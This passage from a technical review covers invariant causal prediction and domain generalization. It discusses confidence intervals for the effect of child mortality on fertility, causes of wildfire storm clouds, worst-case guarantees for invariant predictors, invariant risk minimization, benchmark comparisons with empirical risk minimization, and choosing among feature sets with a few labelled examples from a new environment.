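To estimate the effect of an intervention, Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare the target's expected value under two settings of the predictors, x and x̃:

ACE(x̃, x) = E[Y | do(X = x̃)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]

ACE stands for average causal effect, and "do" means that someone sets the predictors to these values. Without hidden variables, the effect is f(x̃) − f(x), where f gives the target's mean as a function of its causal parents.

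Each accepted set has its own regression and confidence band. Because a country's fertility changes slowly, consecutive years are not independent. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore create artificial data sets by adding residuals to the fitted values in blocks of three consecutive observations. They refit the regression to each data set. The interval for the effect runs from the lowest to the highest value of g(x̃) − g(x) among functions g inside any of the bands.

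The interval has the same guarantee as the bands, so it contains the true effect with probability at least 1 − 2α, which is 80% here. But the block method accounts for dependence between years only in the bands. The invariance test still treats the yearly observations as independent, which would normally make it reject sets too often.

The first example starts from Nigeria's data for 1993. Changing only infant mortality or only under-five mortality has no clear effect on fertility, because at least one accepted model does not include the rate that changes. One model includes only under-five mortality, and the other two do not include it. When both rates rise together, all the accepted models predict higher fertility.

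In the second example, Heinze-Deml and colleagues take all African countries in 2013 and set both mortality rates to the European average. For most countries the whole interval for the change in fertility lies below zero, so fertility would fall. The exceptions are mainly countries where child mortality was already close to the European level. Using a random forest with all nine predictors assumed to be causes gives much narrower intervals, but they leave out the uncertainty about which variables are causes.

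### Predicting a continent that was left out

Heinze-Deml and colleagues also tested their intervals by leaving out one continent at a time, running nonlinear ICP on the other five, and predicting how much the logarithm of the fertility rate changed between 1973 and 2008 in each country of the missing continent. The table gives the share of countries whose actual change fell inside the interval.

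| Nominal coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest with all predictors | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Mean change on the other continents | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The intervals from nonlinear ICP had coverage above the nominal level in every column. At the 80% level, they contained the actual change for 25 of 26 African countries. The random forest's coverage was far below the nominal level in every column.

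Wide intervals reach high coverage more easily, however. ICP's intervals tend to be wide because they combine the bands of several models, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues plot them but do not report their average width. The mean-change baseline, which has no causal content, also reached 95% coverage at the 95% level. A fairer comparison would penalise width as well as misses. Countries on the same continent also share much of their history, so the check is closer to six separate trials than to one per country.

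### Does continent affect fertility only through the predictors?

All these results assume that continent influences fertility only through the nine predictors. Bongaarts (2016), in *Africa's Unique Fertility Transition*, gives a reason to doubt this. In a regression for 71 developing countries in 2010, women in sub-Saharan Africa had 1.1 more births than women elsewhere at the same levels of GDP per capita, education, life expectancy and urbanisation. Desired family size was also higher, by 1.2 children. Bongaarts attributes the difference to social and economic traditions that favour large families, and these traditions are not among the nine predictors.

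But Bongaarts did not include child mortality, and the AIDS epidemic distorted life expectancy in Africa, so child mortality could explain part of the gap. Portner (2023), in *How Is Fertility Behavior in Africa Different?*, supports this with data on individual women. The gap between Africa and other regions was largest among women with some primary schooling and mostly absent among those with secondary education. Portner named child mortality and poor primary schools as the main reasons. The abstract of the published version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How is fertility behavior in Africa different?* (2025), says only that both contribute. Even if these are the reasons, the assumption is doubtful, because the predictors measure school spending and the female share in primary education but not the quality of teaching.

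If continent acts through other routes, a powerful test should reject every set. The three accepted sets are therefore some evidence for the assumption, but a test with little power would also have accepted them. The check on left-out continents doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns changes in fertility. If fertility in Africa were always higher by a constant factor, this factor would cancel out of the change between 1973 and 2008. Heinze-Deml and colleagues mention allowing each continent its own constant offset but do not pursue this.

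Comparisons between countries may also exaggerate the effect of child mortality. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) reports that child mortality accounted for 78% of the variation in fertility between countries in 2010, but changes in child mortality from 1960 to 2010 accounted for only 6% of the variation in how much fertility changed. The paper also cites an estimate from twentieth-century data that a 1% fall in child mortality lowers fertility by 0.14% in the long run, so halving child mortality would lower fertility by about 9%.

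Gobbi and colleagues argue that marriage and inheritance customs explain part of the difference in fertility between countries. They also note that child mortality partly reflects the quality of reproductive health care and access to contraception. Either these customs or this care could be a hidden common cause, and ICP assumes there are none. Lower child mortality probably reduces fertility, as the accepted models predict, but the fertility study gives much weaker evidence for the size of the effect.

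### Wildfire storm clouds

Later researchers had the same difficulty with correlated predictors when they studied pyrocumulonimbus. Very intense wildfires can create these storm clouds, which spread the fire through strong winds and lightning. In *Identifying the Causes of Pyrocumulonimbus (PyroCb)*, Díaz Salas-Porras, Tazi and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes of these clouds in about 18,000 hourly observations of 111 wildfires. The target was whether such a cloud was present, and the 28 candidate causes came from satellite images, weather data and vegetation maps. The environment consisted of each fire's latitude, longitude and starting date.

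They used invariant target prediction with random forests and measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a model ranks cases with a cloud above cases without one. The main weakness of target prediction is that it cannot detect changes in spread, but this matters less here because the mean of a yes-or-no variable determines its whole distribution.

Testing every subset of 28 variables would take more than 250 million tests. Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues instead started with all the variables and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal gave the highest p-value, until the p-value fell below 0.05. Six variables remained: heat flow from the ground, humidity in the lower atmosphere, north–south wind at high altitude, thermal emissions, the energy available for air to rise, and the altitude of the fire. The list agrees well with what meteorologists already believed.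 Dropping the other variables barely reduced accuracy in regions left out of the training data.

This search follows one path through the possible sets and does not intersect all the accepted ones, so it loses ICP's guarantee against false causes. Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues therefore also ran a more exhaustive search on eleven of the variables. They tested all 232 subsets with at least eight members and accepted 60, but the intersection was empty, and testing smaller subsets could not have changed that. The 45 defining sets were too many to be of much use.

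Finally, they grouped strongly dependent variables and tested combinations of groups. The accepted combinations had four variables in common: altitude, geopotential (a closely related measure of height), wind speed near the ground and heat flow from the ground. Of these, only altitude and heat flow had also survived the first search. A follow-up paper, *Learning causal drivers of PyroCb* (Díaz, Varando and colleagues, 2023), describes the earlier adaptations as heuristic and proposes learning both the causal variables and the boundaries of the environments from the data.

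## Predicting in environments not seen before

Predicting fertility on a left-out continent is an example of out-of-distribution generalization, which means predicting accurately on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this task domain generalization, and their domains are what this report calls environments. A predictor built on the causal parents should have an advantage at this task because it relies on a stable relation, but it does not use the information that the remaining variables contain about the target.

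### A stable error and its price

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- Y ← X₁ + ε
- X₂ ← Y + η

The noise terms ε and η are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. The causal predictor estimates Y as X₁. Its error is ε, so its mean squared error is 1, however the equation for X₂ changes. The best predictor from both variables is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is (ε − η)/2, so its mean squared error is 0.5.

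If a new environment raises X₂ by c, the average is too high by c/2, and its mean squared error becomes 0.5 + 0.25c². The causal predictor has the lower error only if c exceeds √2, or about 1.41, which is a large shift compared with noise of standard deviation 1. Reversing the sign of Y's effect on X₂ increases the error more. If the new environment had X₂ ← −Y + η, the mean squared error of the average would be 2.5 plus the mean square of X₁.

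Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a general version of this advantage. For an invariant set S, they consider every new environment in which the target Y has the same distribution given X_S as before, however the other variables change. Across these environments, the mean of Y given X_S has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor. This is because each environment has a counterpart with the same joint distribution of X_S and Y in which the other variables are pure noise. No predictor can have a smaller error there than the mean of Y given X_S, so none can have a smaller worst-case error.

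However, a shift may be milder than the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also study average error in a model where the effect of Y on another variable differs randomly between environments. If this effect averages zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as a regression on all variables. Otherwise, it is sure to have lower average error only if the effect varies enough between environments.

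The argument also holds only if the new environment leaves the target's equation unchanged, which nobody can check on the training data. When relations are nonlinear, a curve fitted to farms that use 2 to 6 units of irrigation also gives little information about a farm that uses 10, even if the true relation is the same everywhere. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly assume linear relations, which avoids this problem.

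### Choosing an invariant set for prediction

ICP's output is a poor basis for prediction because the method is built to avoid false causes and may omit true ones. An example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows the cost. A disease Y has two causes and two symptoms:

- Y ← X₁ + X₂ + ε
- X₃ ← Y + η₃
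- X₄ ← Y + η₄

The causes and the noise terms all have variance 1. The two training environments differ only in the level of X₁, so every set that contains X₁ is invariant across them, and ICP returns {X₁}. A new environment then shifts X₁, X₂ and X₃ by t each and leaves the equation for X₄ unchanged. Linear predictors fitted to the training data have these errors:

| Variables used | Mean squared error in the new environment |
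|---|---|
| X₁ (the output of ICP) | 2 + t² |
| X₁, X₂ (all the parents) | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The output of ICP contains no false cause, but it gives the worst predictions of the four choices at every shift because it omits X₂, which has moved. Predicting from the parents is safe but not the best choice, because the symptom X₄ is informative and its relation to the disease has not changed. Using all four variables is best for shifts below about 1.22.

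Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore changed the aim from finding causes to predicting well. Like ICP, their method tests every subset of the variables for invariance. It then picks the accepted set with the lowest prediction error on held-out training data, whereas ICP intersects the accepted sets. If all the training environments are identical, this method uses every variable, while ICP returns the empty set.

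They tested the method on simulated data with three causes of the target and three variables that depend on it, using 4,000 observations from each environment. The method had lower error in new environments than a regression on all variables, and with more than five training environments it did as well as a regression on the true causes.

The method can exclude a variable only if its relation to the target shifts between the training environments. In the disease example it would use all four variables, because the training data contain no such shift for X₃. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest that cautious users keep the predictions of every accepted set, as the fertility study did for the continents it left out.

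### Images and learned representations

An image classifier can't choose among meaningful variables, because its inputs are pixels and each pixel mixes several underlying factors, such as the object and the lighting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, identify this as the main difference between ICP, which deals with observed variables, and later methods that seek invariance to hidden factors. The causal direction is often different too, because the object causes the pixels, and the target then has no causal parents among the predictors.

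*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) addresses prediction in unseen environments when the inputs are images. It divides the hidden factors behind an image into core features, whose distribution given the class stays the same across environments, and style features, such as brightness or posture, whose distribution can change. The method needs some images that show the same object under different conditions, such as several photographs of one person, but it doesn't need a record of which environment each image came from.

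The method groups images that have the same class and identity. Core features are the same throughout a group, so any differences in a network's predictions within a group must come from style. During training, the method adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the predictions within groups, which pushes the network towards core features. A larger penalty protects against larger shifts in style.

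One experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen shows the problem that the penalty is meant to solve. They trained an ordinary five-layer network to tell whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. They lowered the image quality of the training photographs with glasses, so poor quality became a clue. The network had an error rate of 2% on new photographs with the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern, the error rate rose to 65%, worse than guessing. They report that their penalty substantially improved accuracy under changes in image quality, brightness and colour.

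Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), uses labelled environments but learns its own features. It looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features, such that a single classifier w on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment at once:

w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

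Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Selecting a subset of variables is the special case in which Φ keeps some inputs and drops the rest. The condition is weaker than ICP's in one respect, because with squared error the optimal w gives the mean of the target given the features. Only that mean has to agree between environments, and the spread may differ.

Searching for such a Φ directly is hard, so the practical version, described in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), fixes w as a single number and requires only that it be approximately optimal compared with nearby values. The method also depends on the training environments as much as ICP does. Kostin and colleagues note that in the disease example it produces the regression on all four variables, whose error grows without limit as the shift increases.

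### The evidence from benchmarks

The natural alternative to all these methods is empirical risk minimization, which pools the training data and minimizes the average loss without regard to environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared it with special-purpose algorithms under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing among trained models. When they implemented empirical risk minimization carefully, it matched the best published results across all the datasets. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that methods based on invariance still don't beat it consistently, and attribute this to the small number of training environments. Methods that combine several models did clearly better.

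These comparisons concern algorithms that have to discover invariance from data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected causal features by hand. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. Using published research, they labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. A wider group of arguably causal features also included those with a plausible effect on the target or with effects in both directions. In the diabetes task, which has 25 features, they labelled education and former smoking causal, obesity arguably causal, and high blood pressure anti-causal, meaning an effect of the disease.

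Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. The results went against the causal predictors:

- Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error.
- In 7 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common class.
- The loss of accuracy between familiar and new environments was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones in 7 tasks. The reverse held in only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the majority class.
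- Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had any.
- Invariant risk minimization and similar methods did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough environments.
- ICP named causal parents in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

Mistakes in the labelling are unlikely to explain all this. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and hardly any did significantly better than the full set. The few exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and all left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

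However, the causal models used far fewer features, only 5 of 7,491 in the two intensive-care tasks. The comparison therefore shows that the discarded information helped prediction more than the stability gained, but it is weaker evidence about whether the causal relations were stable. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where these methods succeed.

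### Whether the shifts were large enough

Defenders of invariance reply that such datasets lack the shifts that invariance is meant to handle. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. They looked at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. The relation hardly changed for many non-causal features and changed most for several supposedly causal ones, including race and place of birth in the income task. Either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering. In both cases, the causal models lacked the stability that was supposed to be their advantage.

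Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the target equals ax + s·bᵀr plus noise, where x is the causal feature and r is a list of non-causal ones. The model with all features predicts better when s = 1 in both training and test data, but the model with only x predicts better when s changes to −1 in the test data. However, if the formula is read as a structural equation, r would also be a cause of the target, and the environment would change the target's own equation. The simulation therefore illustrates the effect of a reversed correlation but does not meet ICP's assumptions.

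Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) develop a criterion from this objection in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. A benchmark can favor causal methods only if the misleading correlations reverse in the new environment or become much weaker relative to the noise. A strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in familiar and new environments is a warning sign, since it suggests that whatever helps in one also helps in the other. According to *Spawrious* (2023), only one of DomainBed's seven datasets focuses on misleading correlations.

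The task in that dataset, ColoredMNIST, is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. A digit's colour usually indicates its class in two of the environments and the wrong class in the third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies in the reversed environment of 21.1% for empirical risk minimization and 21.5% for invariant risk minimization, where guessing would give 50%. Twelve other existing methods scored between 20% and 28%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%. A large shift is therefore necessary but not sufficient for these methods to show an advantage. An invariant predictor would have done much better than 21%, but most of the algorithms did not find one.

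Results on clinical data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial misleading correlations and found that methods designed for domain generalization clearly beat empirical risk minimization only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the misleading correlation. The defenders explain why causal predictors lost on the tabular data, but they also concede that a practitioner who expects moderate shifts has little reason to use them. Nastl and Hardt suggest looking at cases with more abrupt shifts, such as predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

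### A few labelled examples from the new environment

In the disease example, only X₁ differs between the training environments, so an investigator cannot tell from the training data that {X₁, X₂, X₄} is the best choice for large shifts. A few cases with known outcomes from the new environment can make this clear. Kostin and colleagues study how many such cases are needed when the training data are plentiful and the investigator has a list of candidate feature sets. The list could be the sets that ICP accepts, which should include the set of true parents even when the accepted sets have no variable in common.

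For each candidate set, they fit a linear regression to the training data. The important quantity is the gap Δ, the difference in mean squared error in the new environment between a candidate and the best one. With M candidates and n labelled examples, every gap must be at least of the order of

log(M) / n

for their procedure to match the best candidate, whose own error must also be close enough to that of the best possible linear predictor. The procedure works as follows:

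1. Split the new examples in half and fit a regression to the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of this regression. If none remains, use the regression itself. This prevents the candidates from making predictions much worse than the new data alone would allow.
3. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and discard those too far from it. Repeat until no more drop out.

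Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require a gap of order 1/√n. With 100 examples and ignoring constants, the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, every algorithm will in some cases have a substantial chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with only two candidates and unlimited training data. In the disease example, the gap between {X₁, X₂, X₄} and all four variables is 0.83 when the shift is 3, but only 0.02 when the shift is 1.3. At the smaller shift, telling the two sets apart takes about forty times as many examples, but choosing the wrong one adds very little error.

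Large shifts thus make causal knowledge more valuable and easier to use. In linear models where the environment adds a shift of size t, the error of an unstable candidate grows in proportion to t², so a few examples can rule it out. Larger shifts don't make it easier to choose among the stable candidates, since the gap between {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} stays at 0.5. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of examples, which grows slightly faster than the number of features.

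Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarisers and sensors whose causal structure is known. They used three training environments with 10,000 observations each and a new environment with a strong shift. In the new environment, regression on all variables had the highest error, and regression on the output of ICP did better. Their procedure, using the accepted sets as candidates, reached a low error with few labelled examples.

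In a second test, on gene activity in single cells, ICP accepted no set, probably because many relevant variables were unmeasured. Kostin and colleagues therefore had to use all 512 subsets of the nine predictor genes as candidates. Their theory covers only linear regression, and they leave open how to extend the procedure to nonlinear models.
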